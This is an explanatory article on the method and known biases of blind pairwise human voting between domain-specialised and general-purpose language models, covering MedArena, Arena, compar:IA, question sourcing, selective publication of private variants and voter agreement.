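# Blind Pairwise Human Voting Between Domain-Specialised and General-Purpose Language Models: Method, Selection Rates and Known Biases

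## What a blind pairwise vote is and what it measures

A blind pairwise vote is a way of comparing two language models, the programs that write the answers in chatbots such as ChatGPT. A person reads two answers to the same question without knowing which model wrote which, and picks the better one. Many such votes give an estimate of how often people prefer one model to the other. Developers, hospitals and law firms use the method to decide whether a system built for their field beats a general-purpose model, meaning one offered for all subjects and not adapted to that field.

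One such vote took place on MedArena, a website where licensed clinicians put their own questions to pairs of models. A clinician asked about a microscope image and saw two answers side by side, labelled Model A and Model B. Model A's answer identified a neurofibrillary tangle, a clump of protein inside a nerve cell that is typical of Alzheimer's disease. Model B's answer described a balloon-shaped inclusion. The clinician chose A, writing that A was correct and that the inclusion in B's answer did not exist. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes the comment in a sample of voters' explanations. Arena, the public website that inspired MedArena, reveals the two models' names immediately after the vote, and according to its *FAQ*, only votes cast before the reveal count towards the rankings.

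A vote is blind when the voter learns which system wrote each answer only after voting. Blinding keeps a model's reputation from influencing the vote, which is important when one of the two systems is a medical or legal product. A doctor who knows that an answer comes from the medical product has a reason to trust it before reading it.

A ballot consists of the question voters answer and the options they can choose from. On MedArena, clinicians choose A, B, tie or neither to show which model they prefer. A vote is decisive if it is for A or B. A system's selection rate is the share of votes cast for it, which is hard to interpret without knowing whether the total includes ties. If 45 of 100 clinicians vote for A, 30 for B and 25 for a tie, A's selection rate is 45% of all votes but 60% of decisive votes.

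### What "domain-specialised" can mean

People use "domain-specialised" to describe at least three kinds of system. In the first, a developer trains a general model further on text from the field, which changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. In the second, the developer leaves the weights alone and adds retrieval, in which software searches the field's own sources, such as medical journals or case law, and adds the relevant passages to the model's input before it answers. In the third, the developer builds a product around an unmodified general model, with instructions suited to a profession such as law and a few tools and checks on the output. One product can combine all of these methods, and its maker may not disclose which it uses.

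A vote between two products compares everything in them at once. Suppose lawyers prefer a legal assistant to a general chatbot in 60% of decisive votes. The margin might come from legal training, case-law search, a newer underlying model, or just an instruction to answer under short headings. A loss for the specialised product is equally hard to interpret, because a well-trained product built on an old model can still lose to a newer model with no specialised training. To credit the training, a tester would have to keep the underlying model, retrieval and instructions the same on both sides and vary only the training, which someone outside the two companies can rarely do.

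Experience at compar:IA, the French government's voting site, suggests that the instructions and software around a model can affect its answers. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that one model on the site, Chocolatine, needed its own system prompt (standing instructions given before the user's question) to perform comparably with the others. They also cannot verify how the closed models they reach over the internet produce their answers. An answer may come from the model alone, or the company's servers may also route the question, call tools and process the text afterwards.

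The vote is still valid for a hospital deciding what to buy, because it tests the whole bundle the hospital will get. But it would be a mistake to read the result as evidence that medical training works.

### Preference in place of an answer key

The usual test of a language model is an exam with an answer key. MedQA, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Chatbot Arena* that tests like this are cheap to run and easy to repeat. But the questions are not open-ended, they can leak into the training data of later models, and for many complex tasks a definitive right answer is hard to establish or does not exist.

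Only about a third of the questions clinicians brought to MedArena resembled the factual recall that such exams test. Others concerned treatment, diagnosis or paperwork. One clinician wanted a sympathetic message to a patient about migraines, and another wanted an appeal to an insurer that had refused to cover the drug empagliflozin for a patient with worsening heart failure. There is no single correct appeal letter to put in an answer key, but an experienced clinician can tell which of two drafts they would rather send.

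A pairwise vote asks readers to choose between two answers rather than mark each out of ten. Chiang and colleagues give a practical reason for this, which is that it is difficult to make a large crowd apply one grading standard. Two readers may give the same answer different marks but still agree on which of the two answers is better.

A blind pairwise vote records which of two answers a person prefers. Ideally, people prefer the answer that is more accurate, safer or more useful, and there is some evidence that their preferences are not arbitrary. Chiang and colleagues found that votes from the general public on their site agreed well with those of expert raters. This is reassuring for the everyday questions people bring to a public website, but less so for a specialised field, where the errors that matter may be ones that only a practitioner would catch.

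Practitioners do not vote on accuracy alone either. Of the 1,571 votes that Wu and colleagues analysed, 153 came with a written reason. About a third of those reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy and clinical validity. These shares are only a rough guide, because fewer than a tenth of the votes were explained and a clinician who finds both answers correct has no reason to mention correctness. One voter preferred an answer for its clearer presentation and better formatting, and that vote counts as much in the ranking as the one about the neurofibrillary tangle. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that persuasive but incorrect answers could win more often than they should.

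A vote is also relative, so a win shows only that one answer was better than the other. Termignon and colleagues warn that comparing two answers can obscure how good either of them is, and that it does not reveal some qualities well, including factual completeness, long-term usefulness and safety. In MedArena, a clinician compared two readings of another microscope image and wrote that both were wrong; one of the models had mistaken brain tissue for liver. A ballot with a "neither" button can record that both answers failed. Without that button, the clinician would have had to call it a tie or give the win to the less wrong answer.

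Voters' standards also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) draws on Arena votes, in which a large and changing public judged the same models over many months. Many of those models were fixed versions, so they stayed the same while, according to the paper, voters became pickier. An answer that satisfied voters one year may receive a "both are bad" vote the next, which makes selection rates from different years hard to compare.

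### From Chatbot Arena to Arena

Pairwise comparison is much older than chatbots. The Bradley–Terry model, which turns the results of many pairings into one strength score per competitor and underlies most of the rankings mentioned here, dates from 1952. Pairwise comparison became a popular way to test language models mainly because of a single website.

LMSYS, a research group that began as a collaboration between UC Berkeley and four other universities, started collecting votes on Chatbot Arena in April 2023. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) announced the site on 3 May in *Chatbot Arena*, with a first ranking computed from a week of votes using the Elo system used in chess. Vicuna, a model from LMSYS itself, came first. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, on more than 50 models. That September it moved to its own address and took the name LMArena.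 LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) gave independence as one reason for the move.

In April 2025 the project became a company, LMArena, which promised that its leaderboard would never be biased towards or against any provider. Five months later it introduced AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives model developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models fare with its users. The company renamed itself Arena in January 2026, when it counted more than 5 million monthly users.

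*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the paid service's revenue grew quickly, reaching an annual rate of $100 million by June 2026, although the chief executive acknowledged that this income depends on usage and does not recur automatically. Forbes Greece's *Arena* (2026) reported that the company raised $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

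Arena earns its money by selling evaluations to customers that include the developers whose models it ranks. Its stated safeguard is that every model goes through the same procedure. Under the April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model must be publicly available and have at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard. The same rules let a developer enter several unreleased versions under anonymous labels and receive the results privately. Wu and colleagues, citing *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), point to a prominent criticism that developers can manipulate their rankings by submitting private models trained specifically to do well on the site.

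If a developer has tuned a general-purpose model to please voters in blind pairs, the model may keep that advantage over a specialist model when doctors or lawyers vote, regardless of its medical or legal knowledge.

Arena now measures more than preference. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) describes its newer measurements of factuality and of agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. Alongside the October funding, Arena also released an Alignment Index, intended to measure how AI departs from human values in real use.

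### Public and professional variants

France's Ministry of Culture and the state's digital directorate opened a public voting site, compar:IA, in October 2024, chiefly because the human votes that developers use to train and test models are scarce in languages other than English. Visitors don't need an account. They type a question, read two answers from unnamed models and vote, and the site then shows the models' names and an estimate of the energy each answer consumed. By 7 February 2026 the site had collected more than 250,000 votes and over 600,000 prompts, and about 89% of its data was in French. The government removes conversations that appear to contain personal information and publishes the rest under an open licence, so outsiders can study, for instance, how much length and formatting sway votes.

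People hesitate to type confidential work into a site that may publish it, and Termignon and colleagues believe that law, healthcare and corporate decisions are underrepresented as a result. They advise against using the site's ranking to judge professional performance, and suggest separate arenas for particular professions, with controlled groups of voters.

Several specialist arenas already exist. According to *DSArena* (2026), Copilot Arena shows programmers pairs of code completions in their code editor, and SciArena collects votes on long answers that draw on the scientific literature. DSArena applies the same approach to data science, asking voters to compare finished analytical reports. LMArena has also worked with DataTecnica to expand BiomedArena, a biomedical track. On MedArena, 357 clinicians had voted on twelve models by 1 November 2025.

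The voters on MedArena are clinicians, but the twelve models they compare are all general commercial ones. Wu and colleagues could not include OpenEvidence or DoxGPT, two products for clinicians, because neither offered an API, which lets one program send questions to another. The votes can therefore indicate which general-purpose model clinicians like best, but not whether a medical product would beat it. Two clinical studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions on that question. Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, describes the dispute as heated and short of independent evaluations.

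## Choosing the systems, versions and questions

The two clinical studies took their questions from different sources and tested different versions of the general-purpose models, so they might have disagreed even if the same doctors had judged the answers. Every comparison requires choices like these before voting begins, and nearly all of them can unintentionally favour one side.

### Models, products and settings

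A hospital choosing between two subscriptions can test the products as sold, but a developer who wants to isolate the effect of medical training needs a matched pair of models. Google's MedGemma and Gemma 3 are nearly such a pair, because Google built MedGemma from Gemma 3, a general model that comes in the same sizes. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* compares the two on tests of general ability, where MedGemma scored only slightly lower. That comparison involved no voting, but a blind vote could use the same pairs.

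In most pairings, the systems differ in more than specialisation. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, most of the medical models did no better than several general-purpose ones, but the systems also differed in generation, scale of training and overall capability. A tester can favour a new medical product, knowingly or not, by comparing it with an old general model. The fairest comparison is usually with the general model that the intended users could have used on the day of the test. If the maker of the specialised product will name its underlying model, the tester can add that model as a third system to get some idea of what the specialisation contributes.

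The tester also has to decide how to reach each system. An API is convenient because a program can collect hundreds of answers under recorded settings. But most people use chatbots through a website or an app, and the two routes do not give the same answers. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and that repeated runs agreed with each other 2.1 points more often. For ChatGPT, the performance gap between the routes was about as large as the gap between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 through the API. Changing the system prompt, the sampling settings and the amount of reasoning did not reliably close the gap between the routes.

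There is also no standard correction for the differences between a model's chat interface and its API. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of harmful and helpful chatbot behaviour, found that ChatGPT-4o behaved better overall in the chat interface than through the API, and referred users to help 40 times more often. With ChatGPT-5, the differences were much smaller and in the opposite direction.

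*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), one of the two clinical studies, compared OpenEvidence with three general models, using APIs for every system. It fixed the general models' temperature (a setting that controls how much answers vary from run to run) at zero. Feng, Patel and colleagues suggest reading the results as a comparison of the systems as a clinician would meet them in an ordinary user interface. Given what Wang and colleagues found, that is an assumption, which the study could have tested by sampling answers from the websites.

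Evaluators also have to decide whether each model can search. If the specialised product searches journals while the general model has search switched off, the vote partly measures access to sources. That may be the right test for a hospital that blocks web access, or for a developer interested in what a model has learned. For most buyers, it handicaps the general model, which normally comes with search. Feng and colleagues switched search on for all three general models. Arena keeps separate leaderboards for text and search, and labels entries with the setting at which the model ran. Arena added "GPT-6.2 Astra (Max)" to both leaderboards in November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026).

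Answer length is harder to settle. Default answers show voters what users would get, but voters may favour a system for writing more. The tester can instead ask both systems for, say, 250 words. Votes then depend more on content, but neither product would normally give these answers, and a system whose usual answer is long and thorough may lose its main advantage. Cutting long answers off at a limit is worse, because it can remove a warning or a dose from the end. A tester with enough voters might use default lengths for the main test and matched lengths as a check.

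How a test counts refusals affects the selection rate. Suppose a legal product declines 10 of 100 questions and wins 50 of the other 90, with no ties. Its selection rate is 56% if the tester drops the declined questions and 50% if they count as losses. Dropping them rewards a system for avoiding hard questions, but an automatic loss is unfair when declining was the right response, as it may be when a question lacks a fact that any safe answer depends on. Testers can let voters judge by showing them the refusal like any other answer. Timeouts and server errors need a separate rule, such as "retry twice, then record a failure", which should apply equally to both systems.

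The tester should record each system's exact version, settings and date, collect all the answers within a few days, and store them. LMArena's earlier rules, the *Chatbot Arena Policy*, required developers to keep a model unchanged for as long as the leaderboard listed it. A product that its maker updates without notice can't meet that standard. OpenEvidence has no public version number, so Feng and colleagues could record only that they had used the version available on 15 June 2026. A reader who sees only "ChatGPT" or "Claude" in a headline can't tell which version a study tested. Feng and colleagues' general models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, while the other clinical study, which researchers at NYU Langone published that same month, tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

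### Where the questions come from

Live questions from the voters, as on MedArena, are the hardest for a developer to prepare for. The clinician who asks also knows the case and can tell whether an answer would help. But the mix of questions depends on who visits the site. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Chatbot Arena's users lean towards software developers, and one sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about Star Trek and none mentioning Chaucer. Live questions also repeat. Of the questions that Chatbot Arena sent to models from the AI company Cohere in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

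A product's logs contain questions that people asked in earnest, and the tester can show each one to several voters. But the questions may be unrepresentative, because users had already chosen that product for them. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a research and education centre, told Spichak (2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*) that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for tricky cases. If many clinicians do the same, OpenEvidence's logs will overrepresent lookups relative to clinical work as a whole, and a general chatbot's logs will overrepresent tricky cases.

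The source of the questions can change the winner on its own. Suppose a specialised product wins 65% of decisive votes on lookups and 40% on difficult cases. If 80% of the questions in its own logs are lookups, its selection rate on a sample from those logs will be 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 40% = 60%. If only 30% of the questions in a general chatbot's logs are lookups, its rate on a sample from those logs will be 0.3 × 65% + 0.7 × 40% = 47.5%. The product wins the first test and loses the second, although the systems and voters are the same.

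Tuning adds to the effect. A developer can see what its users ask and which answers disappoint them, and it improves the product accordingly. Test questions from the same logs then resemble the ones the developer has been working on. Feng and colleagues, who took their questions from OpenEvidence's logs, acknowledge both problems and write that the product's win "should not be overly surprising" given how its maker had tuned it. They say the NYU questions came from an enterprise version of ChatGPT. User habits there would favour general chatbots as a group, while any tuning would mainly help OpenAI's.

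Filtering can bias a sample further. Feng and colleagues excluded follow-up questions, questions in other languages, and requests for translation, documentation or summaries. These exclusions are reasonable in a test of clinical decision support, but they remove tasks for which a clinician might well prefer a general chatbot. Feng and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of one of the systems being compared, lightly reword the questions to protect privacy.

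Sponsors sometimes write the questions, which lets them cover rare but important cases and avoid exposing real patients or clients. It also lets them choose questions that suit their product. The developers of GastroGPT, a gastroenterology model, tested it on ten simulated cases. A blinded panel of experts gave its answers an average of 8.1 out of 10, against 7.0 for Claude, the highest-scoring general model. The experts gave scores rather than votes, but a vote would have the same weakness, because hiding the models' names doesn't affect which cases are chosen. CLEVER, a blind medical comparison discussed later, also relied on cases that its sponsor wrote.

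Anyone can repeat a test that uses public benchmark items, and no competitor controls access to them. But peer reviewers of the NYU study objected that developers had trained the general models on the items it used, which came from MedQA and HealthBench (a public set of health questions from OpenAI). The researchers responded by adding 100 questions from real physicians. Such training can affect votes even without an answer key to score against, because a model trained on a reference answer can produce something close to it.

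Where no neutral source of questions exists, the tester can sample from several sources and report the results for each separately. Feng and colleagues repeated their comparison on HealthBench questions, and OpenEvidence still led, but by a smaller margin. This makes it less likely that the choice of logs explains the whole result. A hospital can do better by using questions from its own staff, provided they come from all the tools in use and from staff who use none.

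### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's release of Llama 4 Maverick, a general-purpose model, in April 2025 showed how much the choice of version can matter. Meta advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version", which put Maverick second, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that researchers then found in the fine print that Meta had optimised this version for conversation, and that it was not the version whose weights the public could download.

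LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes, with the questions and answers. The experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the version Meta released ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. Many models on the leaderboard had nearly the same score, so the fall in rank exaggerates the difference in score. Formatting does not seem to explain the whole fall, because the experimental version dropped only from second place to fifth when LMArena adjusted for length and formatting.

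The Verge reported that Meta had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules. A Meta spokesperson said the company experimented with "all types of custom variants". LMArena said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clear it had customised the model to win human preference. Simon Willison, an independent researcher who had been impressed by the ranking, told The Verge that he couldn't even use the model that had received the high score.

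A vendor in a private trial could also supply answers from a specially prepared version. The buyer can prevent this by opening an ordinary account and collecting the answers itself.

### Private testing and selective publication

Maverick also appears in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, published later that month. Its first author, Shivalika Singh, and several co-authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. The paper examines 2 million comparisons involving 243 models, and identifies 27 private variants that Meta tested in the month before the Llama 4 release and ten that Google tested between January and March. It argues that the leaderboard scores were too high because a developer could publish only its best result.

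The argument holds even if no variant is better than the others. Suppose a developer enters ten variants, each with a true score of 1200 and a standard error of 10 points on its measured score. The highest of ten independent, normally distributed scores lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the top variant can be expected to score about 1215 by luck alone. If the developer publishes only that score, the model will look about 15 points better than it is. The usual 95% interval, roughly 1195 to 1235, still contains the true score, and readers cannot tell that the published score is inflated.

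Repeating the calculation for other cases shows that the expected error grows slowly with the number of variants and is proportional to the standard error.

| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess, standard error 10 | Expected excess, standard error 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 8 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 10 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 11 points |

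On the Elo scale, where a 400-point gap means ten-to-one odds of winning, a 15-point lead corresponds to winning about 52% of decisive votes. Even this small lead can be worth several places in a crowded ranking. Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice under different labels. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 38 points apart, with nine models in between.

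Arena disputed much of this in its reply. It said the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference in their scores was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer that can choose which score to publish still benefits from noise, because it can publish the higher one.

The size of the effect is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in its summary of findings and about 50 points from twenty in the main text. Arena put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which agrees with the last row of the table if the standard error is about 5. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that the paper's simulation mixes lucky scores with real differences between variants. The effect of luck fades as new votes come in, and finding the better variant is part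 of what a benchmark is for.

Arena seems to be right about the luck. If the site scored the chosen variant only on votes cast after the choice, the expected 15-point error in the example would disappear. Pooling those votes with an equal number of old ones would halve it. But "really better" here means better at winning votes on Arena. Fresh votes would have confirmed that the experimental Maverick was good at that, but its score would still have been a poor guide to the model people could download.

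The paper's other main complaint is that, by its estimates, Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) shared 29.7%. Arena objected that an earlier figure of 8.8% for open-source models left out open-weight ones, and put their combined share at 40.9%. The revised paper's figures add up to 38.6%, so little disagreement remains on that point.

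To test how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against a Llama model on a set of 500 Arena questions. The copy trained with 70% Arena data won 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%, but scored slightly lower on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam (65.9% against 66.5%). Arena replied that another language model, not people, had judged the comparisons, which is a fair objection to quoting the 112% as a gain on the leaderboard itself. The experiment still suggests that a developer can train a model to do better on the site's questions without making it more knowledgeable.

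The two sides also disagreed about whether Arena had disclosed private testing. LMSYS (2024) published rules in March 2024 that allowed such tests and let developers withdraw a model. Arena cited these rules in its defence and said that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for. But it also promised to state this explicitly in a future version of the policy, which suggests that a smaller developer could have read the original rules without realising that it could enter several variants.

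Arena's rules of April 2026 address much of the criticism. A developer that wants a score for a model before its public release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ. If votes predate the release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. The paper had counted 205 models that stopped appearing without notice and only 47 that the site officially listed as retired.

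The paper had also asked Arena to publish every private result permanently and to limit each developer to, for example, three variants at a time. The 2026 rules include neither measure. Developers may still test several variants and withdraw any of them, so readers of the leaderboard cannot tell how many variants a developer tested before listing a model.

### Sponsors and safeguards

A company that pays for a comparison including its own product has the same opportunity on a smaller scale. For example, it can run three pilot studies and publish only the one its product won. It may also influence the choice of opponent, settings and questions, and each of those choices can look reasonable on its own. On open voting sites, people who recognise a model's answers can also deliberately vote for it.

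The best protection against selective publication is preregistration, in which the tester deposits a dated plan with a public registry before collecting any votes. The plan should name the systems and versions, say how the questions will be sampled and how refusals count, fix the main measure, and commit the tester to publishing whatever the result. A private plan offers much less protection, since outsiders can't check when the tester wrote it or how many other plans there were.

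Releasing the questions, answers and individual votes lets others recalculate the result, try different rules for ties or refusals, and look for questions that favour one side. Having outsiders do the analysis takes decisions about exclusions and measures away from the people with money at stake. Feng and colleagues, none of whom is affiliated with OpenEvidence, fixed their analysis in advance, carried it out without knowing which system was which, and released the votes. But OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, ran it and paid the voters.

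None of these safeguards corrects for an unrepresentative set of questions. If the questions all come from one product's logs, an independent statistician can accurately calculate the selection rate for those questions, but a hospital whose doctors ask different ones may still buy the wrong product.

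## Choosing the voters and keeping them blind

A hospital that has collected questions from its own staff still has to decide who should vote on the answers. The options range from anyone with a web browser to a cardiologist who sees only cardiology questions. Expert votes cost more and are harder to get, so the hospital needs some idea of how much difference the extra expertise makes to the results.

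### The public, professionals and matched specialists

Members of the public can judge whether an answer is clear, kind and to the point. Those qualities are worth measuring in a chatbot that will talk to patients, and patients are the right people to ask about them, though most can't tell whether a dose is correct.

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare pairs of answers to 25 questions in their field and explain each choice. One dietitian objected that an answer's claim about carbohydrates was misleading. A psychologist called another answer harmful because it gave the person a probable diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. A lay reader could easily have found that answer more helpful than the other.

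Each expert received a $75 gift card, or $3 per pair, for voting, answering two further questions about each pair and writing explanations. For a follow-up, Szymanski and colleagues recruited lay voters through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, at about $12 an hour. At that rate, each vote would cost about 50 cents if it took two and a half minutes, the average on MedArena. Physicians and lawyers usually charge far more than either group was paid, so testers often depend on volunteers.

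Volunteers may not be typical of their profession. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) invited all sixty US professors who had recently taught from a particular contracts casebook, and sixteen took part. Professors at the most prestigious law schools made up 38% of the volunteers but only 22% of those invited.

The sixteen professors cast 2,918 blind votes on short answers to the kinds of questions students ask in office hours. Some answers came from their colleagues and the rest from two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM. The professors chose the AI answer over a colleague's about 75% of the time. Professors whose own answers had done well in the voting were no more likely than the others to reject the AI answers, although only a large difference would be detectable among sixteen people.

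The votes between the two Google systems are directly relevant to specialisation because NotebookLM runs largely on Gemini 2.5 Pro but could also retrieve passages from the casebook in this test. NotebookLM won only about 40% of its votes against plain Gemini. It won just 42% even on questions that the casebook answers, although these voters knew the book well and should have been the most likely to notice any benefit. Salinas and colleagues suggest that long extracts may have distracted the model, or that NotebookLM's own instructions may have made its answers worse. The votes don't show which explanation is right.

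Matching each question to a specialist should help further, since a neurologist ought to notice mistakes about epilepsy drugs that a dermatologist would miss. There is little direct evidence of how much it helps. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments in which physicians marked whether an answer met a set criterion. Physicians disagreed about as often within their own specialty as outside it. This is a weak test, because Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the questions he or she marked most often. Specialists might also catch more errors without agreeing more often.

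Physicians seem to know when a question is beyond their expertise. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians, most of them from neurology departments, mark answers to questions written for medical students. The physicians could abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge, and the median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. A tester who can't match every question to voters with the right specialty could let voters abstain and send only the questions they skip to specialists. Voters' specialties also matter in the study by Feng and colleagues, as does whether the voters already used OpenEvidence.

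Planting errors is the most direct way to find out what a panel can detect. The tester takes a few good answers, changes a dose or a legal deadline in a copy of each, and mixes these pairs in with the real ones. If voters choose the altered copy half the time, they cannot detect that kind of error.

### How far voters agree

The simplest measure of agreement is percentage agreement: of the pairs that two voters both saw, the share on which they made the same choice. Its weakness is that two people can agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula

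κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect if each voter chose each system as often as they actually did, but independently of the other voter. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Suppose two cardiologists vote on the same 100 pairs of answers. Each pair has one answer from a medical product and one from a general-purpose model. The table shows two possible results. In both, the cardiologists disagree on 20 pairs, and each prefers the medical product's answer in 10 of them.

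| | Evenly matched systems | One clear favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the medical product | 40 | 80 |
| Both choose the general-purpose model | 40 | 0 |
| They disagree | 20 | 20 |
| Percentage agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

When there is a clear favourite, each cardiologist chooses the medical product 90% of the time. Two people choosing independently at that rate would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of pairs, so 80% agreement is slightly below what chance would produce.

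Percentage agreement and kappa also diverged in Philipp and colleagues' data. Pairs of physicians agreed on 89% of the answers from a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and on 83% of those from the larger Gemma 3 27B, but kappa was lower for the small model (0.62 against 0.66). Most of the small model's answers were wrong, so two physicians would often have agreed by chance.

A one-sided vote is still worth keeping when its kappa is low. Both cardiologists in the right-hand column strongly prefer the medical product, which is what the tester wanted to know. Their kappa is low because they never agree on which pairs are the exceptions. Kappa also depends on how the analyst records the votes. If the analyst randomly numbers the answers in each pair 1 and 2, and records which number won instead of which system, each number gets about half the votes. Expected agreement falls to 50%, and the same votes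 give a kappa of about 0.60. A published kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless the study reports how the votes were recorded.

Salinas and colleagues faced the same problem, because two professors who both usually preferred the AI would often agree even if they shared no other standard. On hypothetical cases, Gemini won 74% of its votes against professors. Two people who each independently chose Gemini 74% of the time would agree on 62% of pairs. The professors agreed on about 65%, which is weak evidence that they shared any standard beyond preferring Gemini's answers. On policy questions they agreed on about 77%, while a similar calculation predicts at most 65%. Salinas and colleagues conclude that the professors applied a common professional standard, and their best evidence for this comes from the policy questions.

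Experts in other fields agree about as often. In Szymanski and colleagues' study, dietitians agreed on 75% of overall choices and psychologists on 72%. The physicians in Borgohain and Mariathas's data disagreed on 22.5% of cases, mostly over borderline answers. Voters comparing pairs probably also disagree most when the two answers are close in quality. Agreement of 65% may therefore mean that the voters were careless or that the two systems were nearly equal in quality.

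Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of disagreement were more than twice as high when a question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Adding a patient's age, kidney function and current drugs to a question might therefore make the votes more consistent. The gain would probably be small, because missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

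Measuring agreement requires more than one voter to judge the same question. Philipp and colleagues had all ten physicians mark the same 200 questions and assigned two physicians to each of the other 3,600. This is a sensible compromise, since having all ten judge every question would leave time for far fewer questions.

### MedArena's clinicians

MedArena lets clinicians log in through Doximity, a professional network that more than 80% of US doctors have joined, or by entering a National Provider Identifier, the number the US assigns to licensed healthcare providers. The site checks this number automatically, but nobody verifies the credentials that clinicians from other countries must submit. Wu and colleagues report that 84% of the voters who stated their credentials were physicians, and that 62% of voters had at least five years of licensed experience.

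The site asks clinicians to leave confidential patient information out of their questions. A third of the questions resemble factual recall, about another third concern treatment and guidelines, and a fifth concern the diagnosis of particular cases. Most of the rest are requests for help with documentation or with explaining something to a patient. In about 20% of conversations, the clinician asked a follow-up question before voting.

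After 1,571 votes, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking had the highest rating of the twelve general-purpose models on the site, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o (a later section explains the ratings). The order at the top was uncertain. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's lead over GPT-4o could have been chance (p = 0.149), and Gemini 2.5 Pro was added to the site later and had fewer votes. Results for single specialties are based on even fewer votes. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro led in neurology with eight wins from thirteen votes.

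The reasons clinicians gave for their votes depended on the task. Depth and detail accounted for 75% of the reasons on documentation requests, while clear presentation accounted for 60% on requests about communicating with patients. References came up in only about 10% of reasons overall. A language model sorted the reasons into categories. There were only 153 reasons in total, so some of these percentages must be based on a handful of votes.

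According to Wu and colleagues, their voters took more care than voters on the public Arena, where a typical vote takes a few seconds. Clinicians on MedArena spent an average of 2.5 minutes on each pair of answers, but the median was 55 seconds. Each answer was typically about 4,000 characters long, or roughly 650 words. Few people can read two such answers in under a minute, so many clinicians must have skimmed, unless they read much of the text as it appeared on the screen.

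Volunteers' interest also seems to have faded. Wu and colleagues had collected more than 1,200 votes by 23 April 2025, about seven weeks after the launch, but collected fewer than 400 more in the next six months. Because clinicians vote on their own questions, MedArena's votes do not directly measure how often two clinicians would make the same choice.

### Blinding step by step

The tester first replaces the systems' names with neutral labels, such as A and B. The file that links labels to systems should be kept where neither the voters nor the staff running the sessions can open it. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes such an arrangement, though it uses AI judges instead of people, and it also removes model-specific formatting and stylistic markers where possible.

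Software should then decide at random which answer appears on the left, separately for every voter and every pair. Suppose two systems are equally good, but voters choose the left-hand answer in 55% of decisive votes because they read it first. A system that always appears on the left will win 55% of those votes. Random order doesn't make voters less biased, but each system benefits from the bias equally often, so both can expect 50%. The tester should still record the order so that an analyst can check that it was balanced.

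Finally, both answers should appear in the same font, column width and link style, with no logos or product-specific buttons, and at the same moment, because voters can recognise a system by its speed. MedArena streams both answers to the screen as the models write them and shows the voting buttons only when both have finished, so a clinician can still see which model was faster. A tester can avoid this by storing the answers in advance and showing them together.

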